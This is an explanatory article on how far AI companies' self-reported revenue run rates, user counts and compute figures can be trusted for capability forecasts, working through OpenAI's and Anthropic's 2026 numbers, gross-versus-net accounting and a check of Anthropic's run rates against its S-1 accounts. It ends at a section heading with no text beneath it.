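# How reliable are AI companies' self-reported figures as evidence for capability forecasts?

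## What do AI companies report about themselves, and why do forecasters use it?

AI companies publish figures on their revenue, users and computing power. People who try to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work collect these figures, partly because little else about the companies is public. Two of the largest developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI is privately held and need not publish accounts. Anthropic was in the same position until it prepared to sell shares to the public, which it did in November 2026.

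The financial figure the press reports most often is the revenue run rate, or annualized revenue, which is revenue over a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November 2026 with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. If the base period was a month, OpenAI took in a little over $4 billion that month. The figure does not mean that OpenAI has ever taken in $50 billion in a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is strictly the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating sales, but people in the industry often use the term for any run rate. Recognized revenue is what a company records for a past period under accounting rules.

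OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the current user figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users." It doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the total covers only ChatGPT or OpenAI's other products as well. Weekly active users are the people or accounts that used a product at least once in a week, and monthly active users are those that used it at least once in a month. The company reporting the figure defines what counts as use.

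Computing power is harder to express in one number. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). A gigawatt is about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Forecasters usually want a more direct measure of computation. H100-equivalents express capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a particular model. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared.

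A capability forecast, or timeline, is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a stated kind of work. In 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) at July 2033. To see whether the money would last that long, Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, added up the capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had received and found it growing between 2.2 and 3.5 times a year. If those trends continued, the three companies would have received more than all the wealth now in the world by July 2033. A forecaster who assumes steady growth in spending therefore has to say whether that growth will slow before then or AI itself will generate most of the money.

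Heninger's exercise uses company figures to measure the inputs to AI progress, but they can also measure its results. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives both reasons for collecting them: companies use computing power and staff to improve their models, while revenue and usage track the effect that AI already has on the world. Revenue is also an input, since it pays for more computing power.

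### How the figures reach the public

The simplest way for AI companies to report figures about themselves is to announce them. In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Search Engine Land noted that the same announcement included a new $110 billion funding round.

Leaks often include details that companies leave out of their announcements. On 28 July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date. The report drew on figures that OpenAI had shared internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Three days later OpenAI announced, in a statement quoted by CTV News, that "Our models now reach more than one billion active users". That sentence omits the missed target and the word "weekly", and "our models" is a wider category than ChatGPT.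 The two reports may well describe the same milestone, but readers can't be sure from the wording.

Companies also give figures to investors, in documents and in conversation. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic told investors that its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Such figures are meant for a small audience, and the public mostly learns of them when an investor talks to a journalist.

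Finally, companies report figures in regulatory filings. A company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1 before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The cover carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense. The SEC has not confirmed the numbers, but a filing still has more weight than a blog post because auditors examine the accounts and the company is liable for false statements.

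### One figure's path into a dataset

In practice these routes overlap, as they did for OpenAI's run rate in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) describes the sequence of reports. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the run rate had passed $40 billion by mid-August. On 29 September Axios reported that it was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

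Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes most of the gap between two figures reported nine days apart to the difference between gross and net revenue, rather than to lost business. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue (gross) and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps (net). Accounting rules allow both, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. To compare the two companies, investors "grossed up" OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's method, and the result then circulated as if it were OpenAI's own run rate.

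That explanation is probably right but incomplete, and accounts of where the number came from conflict. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the $70 billion to investors, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to a single investor's estimate, made after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have added 70% to the $40 billion from August, which gives $68 billion, though neither Dina nor Mills reports this. That calculation would count some growth twice, because part of the increase Friar described had already happened by August. The $40 billion was also flawed because it included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

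A forecaster who downloads a spreadsheet sees almost none of this. Epoch AI keeps a free database of AI companies, which in early December 2026 held 74 reports of revenue, 51 of usage and 14 of spending on computing. Its entry for this episode is named "OpenAI September 50B", dated 30 September, and rated "Likely", with "Media report" as the source type. A note explains why the *Financial Times* figure supersedes the earlier $70 billion. The entry dates its source to 8 September, three weeks before the date the figure describes. This looks like a typo for 8 October and is harmless here, but people enter these records by hand, so other errors are possible.

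Epoch AI's database uses direct statements from companies, their executives and their staff, along with reports from established news outlets that draw on insiders or documents. It excludes commercial databases so that anyone can check the sources. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines three ratings. "Confident" is for official or primary sources with specific figures, "Likely" is for credible secondary sources such as news reports with insider sources, and "Uncertain" is for weaker sources or claims with significant doubt attached. Each record includes the date the figure describes and the date it was published. Epoch AI converts revenue to a yearly rate, sometimes by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four, and treats run rate and ARR as probably similar for most AI companies.

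The ratings grade the source and how specific it is. An official statement of 1.2 billion weekly users meets the conditions for "Confident" even though nobody outside OpenAI knows what counts as a user, while a well-sourced leak with a clear definition can be rated "Likely" at most. The documentation also lists no field for whether revenue is gross or net, so the notes are the only place that difference might appear. A chart drawn from the numbers alone would set OpenAI's net sales beside Anthropic's gross sales.

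Extrapolations call for caution because they can depend heavily on which sources are included. Heninger used estimates of staff numbers from market research firms, which Epoch AI excludes. Since the end of 2023, those estimates for OpenAI have been about twice the figures in media reports. OpenAI's headcount doubles every year on Heninger's data and would reach 1.8 million in 2033, compared with growth by a factor of 1.7 a year and a headcount of 180,000 on Epoch's. No one expects either number to come true, but the choice of source alone produces a tenfold difference.

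### Four questions about any figure

The $70 billion episode was mostly a confusion about definition, but forecasters can also draw wrong conclusions from a company's figure for other reasons. The questions to ask are what exactly the number counts, whether the company counted correctly, why the number came out when it did, and what it implies about the abilities of AI systems.

Computing power figures, like revenue figures, depend on how they are defined. In her post, Friar did not specify whether 1.9 gigawatts was the capacity at the end of 2025 or the average over the year. Companies also announce capacity that has not been built. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a partnership to build at least 10 gigawatts. By December, according to the notes in Epoch AI's database, Nvidia's finance chief was telling investors that the two companies had still not completed a definitive agreement.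 Epoch now marks the deal as probably cancelled or on hold.

Heninger thinks companies are unlikely to make outright false statements, since they could be sued for fraud, and worries more about vague or selective ones. Epoch AI, however, warns that companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk, and that journalism is an imperfect check. Outside measurements can help. For instance, another Epoch dataset summarizes the recorded ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American survey panelists, which measures usage independently of OpenAI's own count, though only for one country.

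Timing is the hardest to judge because it depends on motive. Anthropic filed its S-1 26 days after the end of the third quarter of 2026, without full results for that quarter. The public learned from Bloomberg that revenue had been $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was a slowdown for Anthropic. Some critics concluded that the company was hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disagrees. He doubts that Anthropic could have prepared results to the standard of an S-1 in 26 days, and expected them in the next amendment. His explanation is more plausible, but a forecaster who relied on the filing alone would still have missed the slowdown.

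A figure can be well defined, correct and not timed for advantage, yet still be weak evidence about capability. Friar's numbers are an example, even taken at face value. Alongside the gigawatts, she lists ARR of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal over the period. Friar says that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. If so, revenue largely reflects how much computing power OpenAI could get. Revenue is still some evidence about the models, since customers would not have used all that capacity if the products were useless, and Friar argues that stronger models lead to wider adoption. But forecasters cannot tell from revenue alone how much of the growth came from better models and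 how much from more computing power.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Most of the visible incentives, most obviously fundraising, favour high figures. Dina writes that in October 2026, during talks over a funding round, OpenAI told investors it expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast is separate from the mistaken $70 billion figure for September. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI has favoured annualized revenue to justify its spending, which has annoyed investors who want a clearer picture. Hiring also favours high figures, because AI companies pay staff partly in stock and a rising valuation makes an offer worth more. Rivalry is another incentive. In late 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue might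 well pass OpenAI's within a year. Two companies in that kind of race each have a reason to prefer the accounting method, time window and product category that put them ahead.

Companies' reasons for withholding figures get less attention because there is no published number to quote. A developer that discloses its training compute gives rivals a hint about the size of its next model. A large compute figure can also bring extra duties under the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company that depends on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services may not want them to know how much it earns or how badly it needs capacity. Private companies and divisions of larger groups can usually withhold such figures legally. When Heninger wrote, Google DeepMind had released no revenue figure since 2020, and he knew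 of none at all for Meta's AI division.

The most common distortion is probably selective reporting, where companies publish favorable figures and leave out others. When the report that its total run rate was flat came out in December 2026, OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Both statements can be true even if the total didn't grow. Companies also publish run rates for some months and not others, and Heninger suspects that they choose the good months. If they do, a series of accurate figures will show the wrong trend, so he uses revenue for whole calendar years. Epoch accepts this risk to get more recent data. Where a company publishes nothing, Epoch has had to improvise, and it once estimated DeepMind's revenue from the number of users.

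## How is a revenue run rate calculated, and when does it mislead?

The simplest way to calculate a run rate is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. Reuters' *OpenAI hits $12 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2025) equated OpenAI's $12 billion run rate with revenue of $1 billion a month. Martin Peers, writing in The Information in April 2026, defined annualized revenue as "(loosely speaking) the last month's revenue multiplied by 12". He wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon so that investors would get proper accounts instead.

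According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both companies multiply their last four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whose source said that Anthropic's four-week figure covers sales to customers who pay by usage. If those sales brought in $2 billion over 28 days and subscriptions brought in $500 million over the month, Anthropic's run rate would be $26 billion plus $6 billion, or $32 billion.

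It makes sense to treat usage and subscription sales differently because usage revenue builds up day by day and calendar months differ in length. A company that earned the same amount every day and multiplied each month's revenue by 12 would see its run rate drop by almost 10% between January and February, because February has three fewer days. Four-week periods avoid this because they all have the same number of days and weekends, and 13 of them make 364 days. Subscribers pay the same fee regardless of the month's length, so 12 is the right multiplier for them. The leaked formula is vague about customers who pay for a year in advance. If Anthropic counted the whole payment in the month it arrived, multiplying by 12 would count it twelve times. Spreading the payment over the year, as accounting rules require for recognized revenue, would avoid the problem.

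Accounts of OpenAI's formula conflict. According to a one-line summary of The Information's reporting in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 12. That covers only 48 weeks, so it would make the run rate about 8% too low, a shortfall of about $2 billion on the $25 billion that OpenAI had reached by the end of February 2026. An error in the summary seems more likely than an error in OpenAI's formula, but some doubt remains because OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

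Strictly defined, annual recurring revenue (ARR) excludes one-off sales that a run rate includes. The difference matters for AI companies because many of their customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Willison cites an Axios story about a company that spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by 12, that bill would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, which was $47 billion at the time. The story comes from an anonymous consultant and may be exaggerated. Still, a bill like that would count toward a run rate but not toward ARR, since the client presumably set a limit afterwards.

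Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, used both "ARR" and "run rate" for the same OpenAI figure. A forecaster should therefore assume that "ARR" in a report about an AI company means run rate unless the report defines it more strictly.

### Why the run rate exceeds the year's revenue

A growing company's run rate at the end of a year is always higher than its revenue for that year, because the company earned less in the earlier months. Faster growth makes the gap larger.

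Let R be the run rate at the end of the year, and suppose that revenue grew smoothly by a factor G over the year. At a time s years before the end, the company was earning at a yearly rate of R × G^(−s). Adding up these rates over the whole year, which means integrating from s = 0 to s = 1, gives the year's revenue:

revenue = R × (1 − 1/G) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing R by this revenue gives the ratio between the two figures:

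run rate / revenue = ln(G) / (1 − 1/G)

By the same reasoning, if growth continues at this pace, revenue over the next twelve months will be R × (G − 1) / ln(G).

| Growth factor over a year (G) | Year-end run rate divided by that year's revenue | Next year's revenue divided by run rate, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 2.49 |
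| 9 | 2.47 | 3.64 |

For an ordinary company growing 10% a year, the run rate is close to the year's revenue, so the difference rarely matters. A company that grows ninefold in a year can truthfully announce a run rate two and a half times its revenue for that year. If it keeps growing, that run rate will be lower than its revenue over the next year.

Reuters reported that OpenAI had roughly doubled its revenue in the first seven months of 2025, to the $12 billion run rate. Smooth growth from $6 billion to $12 billion would have brought in about $5 billion over those seven months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue was growing by a factor of 3.2 a year up to August 2025, and the formula gives a ratio of 1.69 for that growth rate. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate of $21.4 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information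 reports*. At that ratio, its revenue for the year should have been roughly $13 billion.

The formula uses the run rate on 31 December, but a company calculates its run rate from revenue for the whole of December, the midpoint of which is about two weeks earlier. Correcting for this lowers the expected ratio from 1.65 to about 1.57 when G is 3, and from 2.47 to about 2.26 when G is 9.

Growth is also seldom smooth. The gap between run rate and annual revenue will be smaller than the formula predicts if a company grew mostly in the spring, because it had many months at the higher level, and larger if it grew mostly in December. Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 was a little under twice the nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in its prospectus, well within the range that fast growth produces. A gap much larger than steady growth can explain would be worth checking, since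 it could come from a late surge, a one-off sale or a run rate that includes money left out of the accounts.

Mixing yearly revenue and run rates in one dataset can distort a forecast more than using the wrong measure throughout. At these growth rates, a calendar year's revenue is about equal to the run rate in July or early August of that year. If a company triples in size between 2024 and 2025, and a dataset pairs its yearly revenue for 2024 with its year-end run rate for 2025, the second number will be almost five times the first. This is because the year-end run rate is about 1.65 times that year's revenue, which is itself three times the 2024 figure. A trend line through the two points will therefore exaggerate the growth. Using either measure for both years would give the correct factor of three.

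### What a short window picks up

A run rate can mislead when the weeks it is based on are not typical. For example, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an industry event in December 2026 that ads in ChatGPT had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season. After a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, they were at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

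Her reported remarks don't specify the period used to calculate the $3 billion run rate, but it was probably Cyber Monday alone, or at most a few days around it. At $2 billion a year, advertising brings in about $5.5 million a day, or $154 million in four weeks. A $3 billion run rate calculated over four weeks would require $231 million. If Cyber Monday alone supplied the extra $77 million, OpenAI sold about 15 times as much advertising that day as on a normal one. If the run rate was calculated from that day alone, OpenAI needed to sell only $8.2 million, 50% more than usual, and the extra $2.7 million in sales added $1 billion to the run rate.

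Advertisers spend heavily on Cyber Monday because people are shopping, so the spike is weak evidence about spending in January. Advertising revenue has grown even apart from the spike, since its run rate was $1 billion in August. Until OpenAI reports a figure for a month without a shopping holiday, $2 billion is the better figure for forecasters. The choice makes little difference for OpenAI as a whole, because the $1 billion gap between the figures is only 2% of its total run rate.

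A run rate can also be misleadingly low if the period used to calculate it includes a bad week. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 with a billing mistake that deducted too little from most users' allowances for two of its models, Astra and Sol. On 25 November, an OpenAI employee announced that the company had fixed the mistake and users would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* suggests that heavy users may now have to buy more credits or move to a more expensive plan. Without the mistake, some of that spending might have come in November. The mistake would have lowered November's figure a little, but it lasted about a week, so it can explain only part of why the run rate was flat for two months.

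A longer window smooths out such accidents but makes the run rate less current. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion when multiplied by four. That figure reflects the middle of the quarter, around mid-May, so for a company growing quickly it is well out of date by the end of June.

The problem gets worse when forecasters measure growth between two run rates that are close together. OpenAI's figures for 2026 yield very different yearly growth rates depending on which months one compares:

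| Period | Change in OpenAI's run rate | Growth factor if the pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 to end of February 2026 | $21.4 billion to $25 billion | 2.5 |
| End of June to end of September 2026 | up 70% | 8.4 |
| End of September to end of November 2026 | about $50 billion, flat | 1.0 |
| End of December 2025 to end of November 2026 | $21.4 billion to about $50 billion | 2.5 |

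The last row is the most useful because an inaccurate figure at the start or end of the period has less effect over eleven months than over two. Someone who relied on the third quarter alone would have expected OpenAI's run rate to pass $400 billion by the following September.

According to Anthropic's announcements, its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February 2026, more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. Growth at the pace between February and April would multiply revenue by about 190 in a year. If the April figure were 5% too high, perhaps because of one unusually large bill, the factor of 190 would be 40% too high.

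According to Willison, the technology writer Ed Zitron was extremely skeptical of the $30 billion figure. Willison thinks the figures are trustworthy. He argues that lying to investors who had just put $65 billion into Anthropic would be securities fraud, and that the real numbers would come out when the company went public. This is a strong argument that Anthropic didn't invent sales. It is a weaker argument that the company didn't pick a favorable window or announcement date, because it could do that without making a false statement.

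### Gross or net: who is the seller?

A run rate also depends on which sales the company counts as its own. Many customers buy AI models through Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud. The cloud provider bills the customer and shares the money with the developer. Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, the amount the developer records depends on whether it is the principal or the agent in the sale.

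A principal controls the product before it passes to the customer and records the full price as revenue. An agent arranges for someone else to provide the product and records only its fee or commission. Signs of control include being mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, bearing the risk of unsold stock and being free to set the price. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is normally a principal, while a website that takes a commission for sending orders to the shop is normally an agent.

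AI models sold through a cloud provider are harder to classify. The developer made the model, but the cloud provider may have the contract with the customer. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider for sales on Azure and regards net revenue as the more accurate measure. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says that two companies with the same business model can legitimately reach different conclusions. The outcome depends on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

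When a customer buys $1 worth of tokens (the pieces of text by which developers charge for usage) through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the full $1, while OpenAI uses net accounting and counts only its 20-cent share, according to sources quoted in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). This fivefold gap reflects the companies' different deals with their partners as well as their different accounting. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, so under net accounting it would still record about 84 cents of each dollar.

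The same analysis found that half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners. Switching to net accounting would therefore have reduced its total by about 8% (16% of one half). This is within the range of 6% to 10% that a source close to the company's finances gave Axios. The two estimates may come from related information, but the calculation at least shows that the source's range is consistent with the known terms.

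Switching from net to gross revenue would change OpenAI's run rate more than the reverse switch would change Anthropic's, because OpenAI's share of each partner sale is so small. According to Albergotti's source, counting gross revenue, as Anthropic does, would have added up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate in April 2026. That $8 billion is not an estimate of how much Anthropic overstates its own run rate. Taking 8% off Anthropic's $30 billion run rate at the time would remove only about $2.4 billion.

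These corrections are large enough to change which company was ahead. OpenAI had recently said it was bringing in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year.

| Run rate in early April 2026 | Partner sales counted gross | Partner sales counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $30 billion | about $27.6 billion |
| OpenAI | up to $32 billion | $24 billion |

Peers compared Anthropic's $30 billion with OpenAI's $24 billion and concluded that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Four days later, Albergotti concluded that it probably hadn't. Peers's comparison mixed gross and net revenue, but his conclusion also holds if both companies use net revenue. Albergotti's holds if both use gross revenue and the amount missing from OpenAI's figure was close to the full $8 billion. By the summer, Anthropic was ahead under either method. It reported more than $65 billion and OpenAI more than $40 billion, and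 Axios calculated that net accounting would still leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

OpenAI mixes gross and net figures. When The Decoder described its accounting, OpenAI was giving Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reporting the total before that deduction. Its run rate therefore included money it passed on to Microsoft but left out most of what Azure customers paid for its models. Both practices can be correct under accounting rules, since the 20% is a cost of OpenAI's own sales and the Azure sales belong to Microsoft. But neither company's run rate measures the money it has left to spend after paying its partners.

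Whether gross or net revenue is the better measure depends on what a forecaster wants to estimate. Gross revenue is closer to the total that customers are willing to pay for a developer's models, so it suits questions about demand. Net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend on computing power and research. Either works for measuring growth, as long as the company keeps the same method and makes about the same share of its sales through partners.

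OpenAI's partner arrangements have changed, however. If a customer had moved $100 of monthly spending from OpenAI's own service to Azure under the 20% arrangement, OpenAI's monthly revenue would have fallen by $80 even though the customer used its models just as much. OpenAI then stopped receiving the Azure share around April 2026, causing a break in its revenue series unrelated to demand. On newer partnerships, Parekh, in *AI*, quotes The Information as saying that it was not yet clear how OpenAI would account for sales through AWS. KSL reported that by October, OpenAI's figures did not include revenue from sales through AWS or Google Cloud.

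### How $70 billion became $50 billion

These differences in method explain most of the confusion in the autumn of 2026, when the press put OpenAI's run rate at almost $70 billion and, nine days later, at almost $50 billion. In the first report, Mills wrote that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, that sales to businesses had more than doubled over the same period, and that consumer revenue had grown by more in the third quarter than in the whole of 2025.

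Readers could have noticed a problem on the first day. A run rate of almost $70 billion after 70% growth implies about $41 billion at the end of June. Smooth growth from there would have taken it to about $54 billion by mid-August, but earlier reports said it had passed $40 billion as of mid-August. The reports didn't strictly contradict each other, since a run rate of $54 billion has also passed $40 billion, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the figures measured different things.

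The lower figure, $50 billion, fits the other evidence much better. If the run rate grew 70% from the end of June to reach $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June and $38 billion in mid-August. The June figure is consistent with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which is equivalent to $26.8 billion a year in mid-May. The August figure is close to the reported $40 billion, which also included some Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received. On OpenAI's own accounting method, $50 billion is almost certainly right.

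The source of the extra $20 billion is less certain. In April, counting gross revenue would have raised OpenAI's run rate by as much as a third. Adding a third to $50 billion gives about $67 billion, while an investor who applied Friar's 70% growth to the August figure would have reached $68 billion. These results are too close to tell from the numbers alone which calculation was behind the reports.

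Dina notes, citing The Information, that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier reports. The company was in talks over a funding round at the time and had little reason to volunteer a lower number. The earlier reports could still have come from an investor's honest mistake. But because a company can have reasons not to correct a published figure, its silence shouldn't count as confirmation.

The correction helped send the Nasdaq down 1.25% on 8 October and hurt the shares of chipmakers and cloud companies, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026), although technology futures recovered the next day. Nothing in the reports suggested that customers had stopped paying. The correction also lowered the growth rate a forecaster would calculate. Starting from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, a run rate of $70 billion in September implies growth by a factor of 4.9 a year, while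 $50 billion implies 3.1. Forecasters who tie AI progress to revenue growth would have had to move their dates.

$70 billion was also OpenAI's October forecast for its year-end run rate, based mostly on expected growth in sales to businesses. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The run rate would have to grow by 40% in December to meet the October forecast. If OpenAI reports $70 billion in 2027, a dataset that kept the September estimate would show no growth since September, even though the run rate calculated by OpenAI's own method would have risen by 40%.

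## Did the run rates hold up when accounts were published?

Anthropic's S-1 gave outsiders their first chance to test the company's run rates against detailed accounts. The filing, dated 26 October, covered the period up to 30 June 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for the half-year was about 13.5 times the figure for the first half of 2025. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter on 2 November, and a second amendment on 10 November added a run rate for the end of October. The third quarter is the latest available, because the fourth had not ended when Anthropic filed a third amendment on 17 November.

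Readers could have calculated Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from the original S-1 and seen the slowdown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic had stated its revenue for the quarter as 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $197 million, so third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
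|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the second- and third-quarter amounts. The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and certain charitable costs. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

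Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Of the first-half loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. The value of what Anthropic owed the holders rose with its valuation, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months. A forecaster estimating how long the company can keep paying for computing power should use the cash and operating figures and ignore the net loss.

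Earlier leaks of revenue figures also closely matched the accounts. Investor documents described by Fortune (2026) in August put first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion, the same as in the filing. Bloomberg's third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion was about 1% too low. The leaked profit figure was less accurate. According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, while Anthropic filed 15%. The two figures may exclude different items.

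### Adding up the run rates

A run rate measures how fast a company is earning revenue at one point in time, while quarterly revenue is the total earned over three months, so the two can't be compared directly. Testing Anthropic's run rates means using them to estimate its revenue on each day of a quarter, adding up the days, and comparing the total with the revenue in the accounts.

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the formula in the filing, which matches the one that leaked in May. The formula covers roughly the previous four weeks, so the midpoint of that period is about two weeks before the date on each figure.

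| Date of the figure | Run rate | Middle of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | about $9 billion | 17 December |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 29 January |
| 6 April | more than $30 billion | 23 March |
| mid-May (assumed) | more than $47 billion | 1 May |
| 31 July | more than $65 billion | 17 July |
| 30 September | about $71 billion | 16 September |
| 31 October | about $81 billion | 17 October |

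The first four figures come from Anthropic's announcements, which Willison (2026) collected. The company said only that it had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month", so the mid-May date is a guess. The July figure is from press reports. Ehsan calculated the September figure from the second amendment, which also contains the October figure.

Suppose that revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between two neighbouring figures, R₁ and R₂, which are T days apart. The revenue earned in between is then:

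revenue = (T / 365) × (R₂ − R₁) / ln(R₂ / R₁)

For example, the run rate rose from $9 billion to $14 billion over 43 days. Assuming a constant growth rate, it averaged $11.3 billion a year, which amounts to $1.33 billion in revenue over the 43 days. When a quarter begins or ends between two reported figures, the same growth rate gives an estimate of the run rate on that day. The table below shows the totals calculated in two ways, first with each run rate assigned to its stated date and then with each moved back to the middle of the period it was based on.

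| 2026 | Implied revenue, stated dates | Implied revenue, moved back two weeks | Revenue filed | Difference after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.73 billion | −1% |
| Second quarter | $11.1 billion | $12.1 billion | $11.56 billion | +5% |
| Third quarter | $16.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $16.96 billion | +1% |
| Nine months | $31.5 billion | $33.9 billion | $33.24 billion | +2% |

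Taken at their stated dates, Anthropic's run rates imply less revenue than the company recorded in every quarter, and 17% less in the first. If the company had exaggerated, we would expect them to imply more. Correcting the dates removes most of the shortfall.

### Why a run rate lags

When revenue is growing, a run rate based on the last four weeks is lower than what the company is earning by the end of them. If revenue grows by a factor of G a year, the current rate is about G^(14/365) times the run rate. For a business growing 10% a year, the correction is less than half of 1%. At Anthropic's pace between February and April 2026, a factor of about 190 a year, the correction is 22%. When the company announced $30 billion on 6 April, it was probably already earning at a rate of about $35 billion a year.

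By the summer, slower growth had reduced the correction to about 6%, and the two methods give similar results for the third quarter. When revenue falls, the lag has the opposite effect, and a run rate overstates what the company is earning. Anthropic's revenue rose throughout the period, so its figures give no measure of how large that error would be in practice.

### How precise is the check?

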